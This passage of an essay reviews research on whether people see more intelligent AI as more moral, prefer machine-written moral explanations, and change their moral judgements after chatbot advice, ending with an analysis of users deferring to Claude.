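| Study 2b | 2.76 → 4.51 | 2.48 → 4.52 | 4.68 → 4.31 |

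In Pilot C, OmegaAI started out comparable to ChatGPT and rapidly became super-intelligent. This scenario is closer to what people are now living through than a leap from stupidity to genius, and it produced the smallest gain in perceived morality, about a quarter of a point. Part of the reason is that participants already thought the ChatGPT-like system fairly intelligent, so the breakthrough raised its intelligence rating by only about one point, compared with almost three and a half in Study 1b. In both studies, participants rated the machine's morality roughly a quarter to a third of a point higher for each extra point of intelligence. Trust fell slightly in Pilot C, which contradicts Myers and Everett's statement that greater intelligence increased trust in all their studies.

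People who said they were familiar with AI, or who did well on factual questions about it, mostly made the same inference as everyone else.

### Trusted more and feared more

People don't consistently fear a more intelligent machine less, though we might expect them to if they think it would care more about them. Participants saw the more intelligent AI as more dangerous in Pilots A, C and D, and those in Study 3 expected the breakthrough to increase the danger. Perceived danger was lower for the more intelligent AI in Pilot B, where OmegaAI had identified a promising vaccine, and in Study 2b, though Myers and Everett call the evidence from Study 2b weak. Perceived danger hardly differed in Studies 1a, 1b and 2a.

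Myers and Everett think people expect a more intelligent machine to be able to do more damage but also to want to do less, and that these expectations have opposite effects on how dangerous it seems. The answers in Study 3 fit this explanation. When the analysis included both kinds of moral improvement, participants who expected a larger gain in moral motivation expected less danger, while expected moral competence made no difference. If the explanation is right, people are less cautious about the machine's abilities because they assume it means well. But the stories participants read probably matter too. Someone who has just read about a vaccine is picturing something quite different from the autonomous agent in Pilot D, which was rapidly becoming super-intelligent.

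In Study 3, the same people expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy (+18) and more dangerous (+13). These answers are compatible, since someone can trust her own guard dog and still call it dangerous. So we can't infer from a survey showing widespread fear of AI whether the respondents would trust its moral judgement.

### Is it just a halo effect?

A halo effect occurs when one good impression of a person improves all the others, so that a handsome job candidate also seems honest. Myers and Everett argue that a simple halo can't explain their results, because it would raise all of people's judgements together. In their results, greater intelligence raised perceived moral competence more than perceived moral motivation, increased trust in OmegaAI much more than trust in Tom, and didn't reliably make the machine seem safer.

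They also argue that learning that an agent was moral raised its perceived intelligence more than learning that it was intelligent raised its perceived morality. This is less convincing for machines. In Study 1b, the imbalance came from the ratings of Tom. For OmegaAI, the intelligence breakthrough raised perceived morality by 1.1 points, and the morality breakthrough raised perceived intelligence by 1.0. Pilot D showed a clear imbalance for an AI, but Pilot C, which used the same type of rating, did not.

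Myers and Everett are right to reject a simple halo effect, but a weaker one could have influenced participants alongside some real thought about what morality requires. Participants may also have assumed that developers clever enough to make the breakthrough would take care over safety. Myers and Everett reply that the story mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence, and that this assumption wouldn't explain the results for Tom. The first reply is weak, because readers fill in what a story leaves out. The second is better, though people could have different reasons for their inferences about Tom and about the machine. Whether more capable models actually behave better is a separate question, and people could be right that they do even if their reasons are wrong.

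People don't seem to assume that every super-human mind is more moral. Myers and Everett cite a 2022 study by Koverola and colleagues, who found that people associated super-human intelligence with immorality when it came from technology that enhanced a human brain. Tom's pill had no such effect. Perhaps people find a brain implant unnatural in a way that a pill or an upgraded computer isn't.

The participants in these studies never saw OmegaAI decide anything and never had to choose between its verdict and their own, so their ratings can't show whether anyone would defer to it. Myers and Everett recommend experiments in which people watch a machine act or get advice from it.

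Ratings of real systems show a less consistent link between capability and morality. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, an ant and a corporation. Among the AI systems, Cicero, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, had the highest rating for planning and self-control but a relatively low one for moral agency. A Tesla in Full Self-Driving mode had the highest rating for moral agency, about the same as a chimpanzee's. However, the researchers measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm someone and how much it would deserve to be held responsible. Something can be responsible for harm without being good, so these results don't contradict the OmegaAI studies. They do suggest that people judge a real machine partly by what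 it does, since a car can run somebody over while Cicero only plays a board game.

### Judging the answers without knowing who wrote them

People can also judge a machine's morals by reading what it writes. If they don't know that a machine wrote the text, the machine's reputation for intelligence can't influence their judgement.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model. Their 286 American participants compared ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one passage and a student on an introductory philosophy course had written the other. The researchers chose the best answers from a group of 68 students but used GPT-4's first attempt each time. Only seven participants guessed that a machine had written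 any of the passages.

For each pair, participants said which author seemed more intelligent, more virtuous, more trustworthy and so on. A participant who always chose GPT-4 scored −10 for that quality, and one who always chose the student scored +10. The average was −2.96 for intelligence, −1.54 for trustworthiness and −1.17 for virtue, and there was no difference for compassion. Out of ten pairs, then, the average participant chose GPT-4 as the more virtuous author about one more time than the student. The preference for GPT-4 was statistically very clear but not overwhelming. It was strongest for qualities that have more to do with thinking than with feeling, much as people expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to gain more in moral competence than in moral motivation.

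The questions were easy. Half of the acts were obvious wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and half were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Participants were therefore mostly comparing how well two authors explained verdicts they already agreed with. GPT-4's passages were also longer, at an average of 405 characters compared with 324. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to style.

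Later in the same session, Aharoni and colleagues told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them to pick it out. Four in five were right more than half the time. Participants had just preferred the chatbot's moral explanations, but they still thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever surpass humans in moral intelligence (2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5) and were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice (2.38).

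*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In a separate study, people also preferred a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements to those of ordinary Americans, again by small margins.

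The Decoder's headline overstates the results. The raters were members of the public, and The Ethicist's questions have no established correct answers, so the ratings show that people liked the advice, not that it was right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such studies need to be taken with a grain of salt because the column's questions are so difficult. Appiah also writes for newspaper readers who want to see a problem explored, while OpenAI trained GPT-4o to satisfy the person asking, which may account for a small difference in ratings.

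In the 2023 pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried to remove the effect of style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example before it answered twenty of the column's dilemmas. *The AI Ethicist: Fact or Fiction?*, which Christian Terwiesch and Lennart Meincke of the same university circulated that year, suggests that the audience matters too. People recruited online preferred GPT-4's advice 60% of the time when they had to choose, but business students and a panel of academics and clergy had no significant preference.

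In the most recent test, *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed people justifications for moral and non-moral choices and asked whether a human or a language model had written each one and whether they agreed with it. People did not prefer the human justifications overall, and they favoured the machine's in particularly hard moral cases. But they agreed less with justifications they believed came from a machine, whoever had written them. The first experiment used two versions of GPT-3.5, which was already old when the paper appeared.

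This looks like a prejudice against machines, which would make people less likely to defer to them. But people may also decide that a machine wrote an answer because they dislike it. Garcia and colleagues found that people tended to disagree with answers that weighed costs and benefits, possibly because they expected machines to reason that way. The blind ratings show that a language model can sound like a good moral judge. They can't be evidence that people infer morality from capability or defer to machines, because the raters didn't know a machine had written what they were reading.

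### Machines and gods

The Vatican's worry that people may treat AI as greater than themselves suggests that people may also think of AI in some of the ways they think of gods. Nicolas Spatola and Karolina Urbanska tested this in two experiments in *God-like robots* (2020). In the first, participants rated their positive and negative attitudes to various beings. A statistical method that groups similar ratings put AI and robots with divine beings, and humans with other animals.

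In the second experiment, a word for a divine, artificial or natural being flashed up too briefly for participants to notice. They then decided as fast as they could whether a string of letters was a real word. After words for gods or machines, they recognised religious words faster than neutral ones, which suggests that thinking of machines brings religious ideas to mind.

Neither experiment shows that people think machines are good. Spatola and Urbanska point out that people are both afraid of AI and attracted to it, as they are with gods. The gods of many religions are powerful without being kind. A person could strongly associate AI with religion and still reject its judgment about a hospital bed.

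Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright measured something closer to behaviour in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2023). In eight pre-registered experiments with 2,462 participants, people who had been led to think about God were more willing to consider an AI system's recommendations and relied less on human ones. The recommendations were for things like films, food, mutual funds and dental procedures. Data on the use of automated financial advisers in 21 countries were consistent with this result.

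Karataş and Cutright found that thinking about God made people feel small and reminded them that humans make mistakes, which lowered their opinion of human advice. They found no support for the idea that AI benefits because it seems as mysterious as God. If they are right, people can come to accept a machine's advice because they think less of human judgement, without thinking any better of the machine. But Don Moore and colleagues challenged the effect itself in a 2024 letter to the same journal. Even if the effect is real, letting an algorithm choose a mutual fund doesn't show that a person would let it decide what is right.

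## Do people change their moral judgements to match a machine's?

People tend to object when a machine makes a moral decision, but a few sentences of advice from a machine can change what they think is right. These findings are compatible, because a ward manager can insist that no computer should choose between her patients and still come to agree with the computer's choice after reading its advice.

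### Who should make the decision?

Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for reluctance to rely on an algorithm, even one that performs better than a person. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray looked for it in nine studies of driving, parole, medical and military decisions. In the first, about 240 people from the United States and Canada read about a new car in which either a human driver or a computer program would make life-and-death decisions, and rated how acceptable this was on a five-point scale. Ratings averaged 4.33 for the driver and 2.80 for the program.

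Those participants may have expected the program to decide badly. In a later study, either a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp decides to go ahead with a risky operation on a child, and the operation succeeds. Participants still found it less acceptable for HealthComp to make the decision (2.71, compared with 3.43 for the doctor). The difference was linked to a belief that HealthComp was less able to think and plan than the doctor. Participants also thought it could hardly feel anything, but this didn't reliably explain their objection.

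If people object because they doubt that a machine can think, they should object less to one that clearly thinks well. Bigman and Gray tested something close to this by varying HealthComp's success rate. When HealthComp and the doctor both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose HealthComp to make the decision. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% chose HealthComp.

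But the better record helped only when people saw HealthComp and the doctor side by side. Other participants rated only one of the two, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and for them a success rate of 95% made no significant difference. They rated the expert HealthComp (2.63) below an average doctor (2.94), though this gap just missed statistical significance. So a hospital that wants its staff to accept a machine's decisions would do better to publish the staff's error rate next to the machine's than the machine's alone.

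The 72% who chose HealthComp may have done so because they thought it was better at predicting whether an operation would work, since the success rate measured how often decisions turned out well. They could choose it for that reason without deferring to it on the moral question of how to weigh a child's risk of death against his risk of paralysis. They were also delegating the decision, and the study didn't test whether their own views of the operation changed.

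Bigman and Gray also tried to reduce the aversion by giving HealthComp an expressive voice and having it claim to feel emotions, but this didn't make it significantly more acceptable. Limiting it to giving advice was more promising. When 100 people could choose who should make the decision, 4 chose HealthComp, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor after hearing HealthComp's recommendation.

People may also accept a machine that enforces moral rules made by someone else. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, call this role moral compliance. For example, a clothing company that has decided not to buy from factories that use forced labour could have an AI system check its suppliers' records. In five studies, consumers evaluated AI systems in such roles more positively than they evaluated people. Nyilasy and colleagues found that this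 was because consumers suspected people, but not the AI, of ulterior motives.

That suspicion of people is reasonable. A colleague who checks whether the manager followed the hospital's bed policy might owe her a favour, and a computer doesn't. But the company that sells the system might have motives of its own. It is also hard to check compliance without making moral decisions. If the policy gives the bed to the patient who would "benefit most", the checker has to decide whether benefit means a better chance of survival or more years of life, which is what people disagreed about in the first place.

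Most people in the HealthComp study wanted a doctor to decide with a machine's advice. This keeps a human in charge, but it protects human judgement only if the doctor can consider the advice without simply adopting it.

### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then tested whether people would follow its advice, and reported the results in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023).

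The participants, all living in the United States, each considered one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a person can flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people normally approve of flipping the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger. Before judging, each participant read one of six answers from ChatGPT, three in favour of sacrificing one person to save five and three against. In half of the conditions, participants were told the answer came from ChatGPT, and in the other half, from "a moral advisor".

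In both dilemmas, people who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it than people who read an argument against it. In the bridge dilemma, most participants agreed with whichever argument they had read. It made little difference whether they thought the argument came from ChatGPT or from a moral adviser. The difference between the two came closest to statistical significance in the bridge dilemma (p = 0.054).

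Participants also underestimated the effect. When Krügel and colleagues asked whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said yes. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so if participants had been right about themselves, the judgements they said they would have made without it should have been similar in both groups. But these judgements differed between the groups almost as much as the real ones did. Only 67% thought that the other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

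The experiment had no group that judged without advice, so it can't show whether the arguments for the sacrifice or those against it had more effect. The analysis also covered only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly identified both who gave the advice and what it recommended. Krügel and colleagues planned this exclusion in advance, and it makes sense for a comparison between advisers. But people who remember advice may be the ones it influenced most, so the average effect on everyone who read it was probably smaller.

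*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied people who worked with an adviser every week, rather than people who read a screenshot from a stranger's chat. For three months, 62 US military cadets took part in a command-and-control simulation with an assistant that gathered intelligence and helped to validate targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. Each cadet then had to choose among five outcomes of an imaginary war. In one, all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live, with about six million deaths. In another, all the civilians would die and all the soldiers would live, with about four million deaths. The other three were compromises between these.

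After the cadets had chosen, their assistant recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant (49%) changed their answers, as did ten of the 21 with a human assistant (48%). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answers again. Sixteen of the 30 ended up back at their original choice.

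The robot and the person had almost identical effects, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be twenty percentage points in either direction. All the cadets also received the advice in the same order. Most had started out closer to protecting the civilians, so the second piece of advice, which was to protect them, was probably easier to follow than the first. The recommendation to sacrifice civilians changed many answers for a few minutes, but by the end only one cadet was less protective of civilians than at the start, while about a third were more protective.

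Algorithm aversion does not seem to work the same way for advice as it does for decisions, because the machine did not have clearly less influence than the human adviser in both experiments. People who don't want a machine to make a moral decision may still be about as open to its moral advice as to a person's.

### Do the changes last?

People who agree with an adviser during an experiment may return to their old view soon afterwards. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, checked for this by questioning people again two weeks later. They set up two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which forbid some acts even when they would do the most good, and the other from utilitarian principles, which judge acts by their consequences for overall well-being.

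Lyu and colleagues measured the effect with process dissociation, which separates how much people care about moral rules from how much they care about consequences. Counting how often people approve of harming one person to save several wouldn't separate the two, because someone who approves less often may care more about rules or less about consequences. The method uses twenty dilemmas. In ten of them, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so it is right judged by its consequences but wrong judged by moral rules. In the other ten, the act would do too little good to justify the harm, so it is wrong by both standards.

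The method assumes that a person judges by consequences with probability *U*. When she doesn't, she rejects the harm on principle with probability *D*. She should therefore reject the harmful act with these probabilities:

- when the theories agree: *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*
- when they disagree: (1 − *U*) × *D*

The utilitarian score, *U*, is the share of dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm when utilitarianism and deontology agree, minus the share in which she rejects it when they disagree. The deontological score, *D*, is the second share divided by (1 − *U*). Suppose someone rejects the harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where the theories agree and in five of the ten where they disagree. Her utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her deontological score is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. Either score can rise without the other falling.

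In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, they judged each dilemma again after discussing it with one of the two chatbots, exchanging two or three messages on average. The two groups then differed by a large amount on both measures. People who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on the deontological measure than people who had talked to the utilitarian one, and the utilitarian group scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on the utilitarian measure.

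Two weeks later, participants judged the dilemmas alone again. The differences were now 0.53 and 0.73 standard deviations. Lyu and colleagues describe this as "only slight decay", but that understates the change in the deontological difference, which had shrunk by about two-fifths. Both effects were still clearly present, which the researchers take as evidence that people had internalised the chatbots' principles. But participants judged the same twenty dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their previous answers and wanted to be consistent. New dilemmas would have been a better test of whether they had adopted a principle.

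The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that did not talk to a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on the deontological measure and 0.75 lower on the utilitarian one. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 but had no reliable effect on deontological ones.

These participants also gave their views on eleven proposed policies, including legal euthanasia, compulsory military service and restrictions on owning guns. The chatbots hadn't discussed politics. The deontological chatbot appeared to make people less likely to vote for each policy by increasing their deontological inclination. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry more about breaking moral rules prefer to leave things as they are, because supporting a new policy feels like taking part in any harm it does.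 The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect, perhaps because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what they will be.

If this holds up, a chatbot could influence people's politics without mentioning politics. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about the dilemmas. The experiment randomly assigned the chatbots, so it shows that they changed people's moral inclinations. Because the inclinations themselves weren't randomly assigned, their link to policy views is a correlation, which some other difference between people may partly explain.

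Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, that the effects of short conversations persist and even strengthen over two weeks. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral eight ordinary acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot tried to change their judgement. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

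The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness if it was below. The main analysis covered 26 people who had experienced both kinds of argument. When the chatbot argued for strictness, their average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 (d = 1.58). When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.49 to 7.10 (d = 0.74). After neutral conversations, the average stayed at 5.40. The shift toward leniency was therefore less than half a point on the scale, though it counts as fairly large in standard deviations.

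Two weeks later, the averages were 4.67 and 6.97, both slightly further in the direction the chatbot had argued for than straight after the conversation. Neither further shift was statistically significant, so although these shifts are the basis for the claim that the effects strengthened, the data support only the conclusion that the effects lasted.

Regression to the mean weakens even the claim that the effects lasted. A person who gives an act an unusually high rating one day will probably give it a lower one next time, even if nobody has talked to her about it. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which is where they would tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for this using the acts that participants had rated above the midpoint and then not discussed. These ratings didn't change over the five-minute conversation, so drift can't explain the immediate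 effect. But they fell over the following two weeks, so some of the leniency that remained by then would probably have appeared without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues tested the two periods separately, but they don't report a comparison across the whole period, which would show how much of the change was due to the chatbot.

They also suggest that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people, citing earlier research in which conformity to others' opinions faded within three days. But their experiment had no human persuader, and a five-minute discussion tailored to one person is a much stronger intervention than learning what other people think. A fair comparison would give a human persuader the same five minutes and instructions.

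### Do the machine's reasons matter?

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer. Many participants went along with the group at least some of the time. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted his method to moral dilemmas, with 165 participants in Russia. Some joined a video call with six actors who posed as participants and all gave the same answers. Others heard answers from what they believed was an autonomous AI system, but was actually a human assistant playing recordings of a synthetic voice. For one group the AI only gave its answer, and for another it added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. A control group answered without any influence.

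Venerina and colleagues measured conformity as the average distance between people's answers and a set of "predicted" answers. The distance was 1.12 for people who heard the human majority, 1.23 for those who heard the AI with reasons and 1.56 for those who heard the AI without reasons. The researchers interpret a shorter distance as more conformity and conclude that an AI that gives reasons influences people about as much as a human majority does.

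It is hard to tell whether this interpretation is right, because the paper's description of the "predicted" answers contradicts itself. It says that these answers came from the control group, but also that the actors and the AI were scripted to oppose the control group's answers. Suppose the control group rates pushing a man off a bridge at 2 on a five-point scale, and the actors all rate it at 4. A participant who ignores the actors and answers 2 is at distance 0 from the control group and distance 2 from the actors. A low score on the index therefore means conformity if the index measures distance from the scripted answers, but independence if it measures distance from the control group's answers. In the second case, the published result would be reversed, and the AI that gave no reasons would have influenced people most.

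The published interpretation, that giving reasons made the AI more influential, is probably correct, because it fits what people said in interviews after the experiment. People who had heard no reasons from the AI tended to dismiss it. One called it "simply a soulless machine", and others assumed its developers hadn't finished training it. People who had heard reasons were more likely to describe the AI as knowledgeable and to say it had helped them.

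However, Venerina and colleagues don't report how far the control group's answers were from the "predicted" ones, so we can't tell whether the AI without reasons had any influence. It's also unclear what the AI was arguing for, because they describe its scripted answers as deontological in the method but write in the discussion that it made people more utilitarian. The difference between the human majority and the AI with reasons wasn't statistically significant, but groups of about forty people are too small to show that the two were equally influential.

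Participants said their answers aloud and also wrote them on a private form. Among those who heard the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones. The figure was 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't. Participants often pretended to agree with the human majority, but hardly ever with the AI. One explained that a crowd might judge him, whereas an AI could do nothing to him.

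The ward manager may go along with a senior colleague's choice of patient while privately disagreeing, but if she says she agrees with the computer, she probably does. A machine's influence is therefore less coercive than a group's, but it may also be harder to notice, because she feels no pressure that would prompt her to question it.

### Deference or persuasion?

All these experiments measured moral influence, which is any shift in a person's moral judgement that a machine causes. A shift can come from the machine's reasons or from its standing, and only the second is deference. Researchers could separate the two by changing one thing at a time:

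| Change | If people are deferring | If the reasons persuade them |
|---|---|---|
| Give the verdict without reasons | They still follow it | They mostly ignore it |
| Credit the same reasons to a source that nobody trusts | They mostly ignore it | They still follow it |
| Reveal afterwards that the machine was faulty | They drop the new view | They keep it if the reasons still seem good |
| Present new cases without the machine | They have little to go on | They apply the same reasons |

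Of the studies here, the Asch experiment came closest to the first test, with its AI that gave no reasons. On the more likely interpretation of the index, people followed this AI less than the one that gave reasons, which suggests persuasion. But giving reasons can also make a machine seem more expert. Someone who hears a confident reference to "the principle of double effect" may not follow the argument and may simply conclude that the machine knows its ethics. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons agreed that it knew more about morality than he did, yet said the decision was his own because he believed the position was correct. He may have been deferring, persuaded or both. Researchers could find out more by giving some people irrelevant reasons that sound equally learned. If these swayed people as much as good reasons did, the content of the reasons wouldn't be what mattered.

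Krügel and colleagues came close to running the second test when they gave people the same answers under different labels. The labels made little difference, which again suggests that the text itself was the main influence. But participants may have trusted ChatGPT and the moral adviser about equally, and deference would then produce the same result. To rule this out, the study needed a source that participants had no reason to trust, such as a program that picks its answers at random.

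The Hong Kong experiment gives the clearest evidence that a machine can influence people's moral judgements without their deferring to it. Its designers instructed the chatbot to ask questions and raise considerations, and never to reveal which way it was trying to move the person. If it followed these instructions, participants had no verdict to defer to, and changed their ratings because of what came up in the conversation. A machine built like this could greatly influence the moral judgements of people who would never knowingly defer to it.

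The military study is harder to interpret. The assistant's advice added no new facts, since the cadets could already see how many people would die under each option. Cadets said they were just following the assistant in only a small share of explanations, never more than 8%. Several who had worked with the robot explicitly rejected its authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Tossell and colleagues conclude that the advice changed how the cadets weighed the considerations, and that the cadets weren't blindly obeying it.

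That is plausible, but the cadets' explanations are weak evidence for it. The ChatGPT experiment showed that people can be influenced by advice and sincerely deny it, and a cadet who deferred to the assistant might well have found a more respectable reason afterwards. The speed with which cadets changed their minds again doesn't settle the question, because they may have been following whatever the assistant last recommended, or its second message may have reminded them of something they already cared about.

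Much of the influence in all these studies may come from reminders. Most people see some merit in both sides of a trolley dilemma, so a paragraph about one side can change their answer even if it teaches them nothing and gives them no reason to trust its source. People influenced this way are neither deferring to the advice nor changing their minds after careful thought. This explanation would fit Krügel and colleagues' description of ChatGPT's arguments as well phrased but not particularly deep. It would also explain why the cadets changed their answers so easily in both directions.

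Lyu and colleagues found that the effects of discussing twenty dilemmas with a chatbot persisted after two weeks without it, and may even have extended to policies it never mentioned. The discussion therefore seems to have done more than remind people. If they had only deferred to the chatbot's verdicts, they would have had little to guide their judgements of those policies. This is the best evidence here that a chatbot can change how people reason about moral questions, though the reservations about memory and correlation still apply to the study.

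None of these researchers tried the third test, although it would have been easy to run. Venerina and colleagues told participants at the end that the AI's answers had been staged, but they don't report asking anyone to judge the dilemmas again. A participant who went back to her first answer after hearing this would have shown that she had been relying on the AI's standing.

### Does it matter how capable the machine seems?

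People are thought to defer to a super-human machine because they believe it is more capable than they are. Testing this requires varying how capable the machine appears and measuring whether people's own moral judgements change. The five studies of influence measured changes in judgement but didn't vary the machine's stated ability. Bigman and Gray varied HealthComp's success rate but measured only whether people would let it decide.

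The machines in the influence experiments didn't seem particularly super-human either. Krügel and colleagues introduced ChatGPT as a chatbot that "uses deep learning to talk like a human". The cadets had spent three months with an assistant that was useful for intelligence work, and some of them thought it had no idea about morality. The machines still changed people's moral judgements, so a machine can do that without people seeing it as super-human. We can't tell from these experiments how much more influence it would have if they did.

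A better experiment would give people a moral verdict without reasons, telling some that it came from an ordinary program and others that it came from a system that outperforms every human expert. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second changed their answers to match, the extra 20 percentage points would be due to the machine's perceived ability, because nothing else differed. Two more groups could receive the same verdicts with reasons, which would show whether people also examine an argument less critically when they think a brilliant machine produced it.

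Even those 20 points might not all be strict deference, because some people might treat the machine's verdict as one more piece of evidence to weigh against their own reasons. The researchers could test this by giving everyone a relevant fact the machine didn't have, such as a patient's sudden collapse. People who were still weighing reasons should then reconsider, while people who had let the verdict replace their own reasons would not.

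## Who brings moral questions to machines in daily life, and how much do they hand over?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the dilemma and supplied the machine's advice. In daily life, people decide for themselves whether to ask a machine about right and wrong. The evidence on this comes from surveys of what people think of the idea and records of some people's conversations with chatbots.

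### What people say they want

Most Americans don't want AI to give religious guidance. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), a June survey of American adults, asked "How much of a role do you think artificial intelligence (AI) should play" in ten areas. For "advising people about their faith in God", 3% of the 2,518 people who got this question chose a big role, 8% a small role and 73% no role, while 16% weren't sure. No other area had as high a share choosing no role. That share was 66% for judging whether two people could fall in love and 36% for mental health support.

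Willingness to ask a chatbot about God isn't a direct measure of views on moral advice, since a person who would never do so might still ask it whether to report a colleague. Pew Research Center also asked all 5,023 participants whether AI would ever reach a point "where you would trust it to make important decisions for you". Thirteen per cent said yes, 54% said no, and 33% weren't sure. Ten months earlier, 13% had said yes and 63% no, so the fall in refusals was matched by a rise in people who were unsure. The question is about letting AI make decisions, and in the HealthComp study people objected less to a machine that only gave advice.

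Some Christians seem more open to spiritual guidance from AI than Pew's figures suggest. Barna, a firm that studies religion in America, surveyed 1,514 adults in November 2025 with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* reports that "a meaningful share" of Christians consider AI's spiritual guidance as trustworthy as a pastor's, although large majorities worry that it could misinterpret scripture or replace God. Christianity Daily reported in its headline that half of practising Christians trust AI for spiritual growth. That needn't contradict Pew's result, which covers all adults. "Spiritual growth" is also vague, and someone could trust a chatbot to suggest a Bible-reading plan but not want it to advise anyone about their faith.

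### What people ask Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations that members of the public had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Sharma designed and ran the analysis. Their two co-authors are at the University of Toronto.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations for them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those it judged irrelevant, such as technical requests, and kept 110,233, or about 7%. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation for several risks, from none to severe. The models then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, using phrases that illustrate what users wrote without quoting it.

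One of the risks, "value judgment distortion potential", is close to moral deference. The table shows how often it occurred, using rates from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Rating | What the user does | Share of conversations | Number in every 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks Claude's opinion about values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 | 1,430,000 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks Claude to judge right and wrong, for example whether she is a good person | 1 in 210 | 476,000 |
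| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgement, for example by trusting only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |

These rates don't show how often people bring moral questions to Claude. If a user asks whether to forgive her brother, and Claude helps her work out what matters to her, the rating is "none".

Users handed over actions more often than moral judgements, except in the most extreme cases. The researchers found 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for "action distortion", in which users had Claude make personal decisions or write messages for them, compared with 7,883 for value judgements. Severe potential was more common for value judgements than for actions, where it appeared in about 1 conversation in 6,000.

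Sharma and colleagues call a value judgement distorted when it isn't true to the person's own values. Those values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers rated the *potential* for distortion, meaning how far the user had let Claude judge for them. A conversation can therefore be rated as potentially distorting even when Claude's verdict is correct. Suppose a woman whose husband hits her repeatedly asks whether she is wrong to leave, and Claude firmly tells her she isn't. The conversation could get a moderate rating, though many people would say Claude answered well. The researchers say that deference isn't always a problem.

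### Treating Claude as an authority

The models also rated "authority projection", which is how far users placed Claude's judgement above their own. Mild cases, such as a user telling Claude that it was the expert on a subject, appeared in about 1 conversation in 175, and severe cases in about 1 in 3,900. Some users in the severe cases called Claude "Master" or "goddess", asked permission to sleep, or said they submitted to it.

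Even these small numbers include some mistakes. Among the 539 conversations with moderate or severe ratings, the most common role for Claude was expert or mentor. In the next most common group, users reversed the roles and made Claude call *them* "Master". Other conversations involved role-play, which is poor evidence of what a person believes about a machine.

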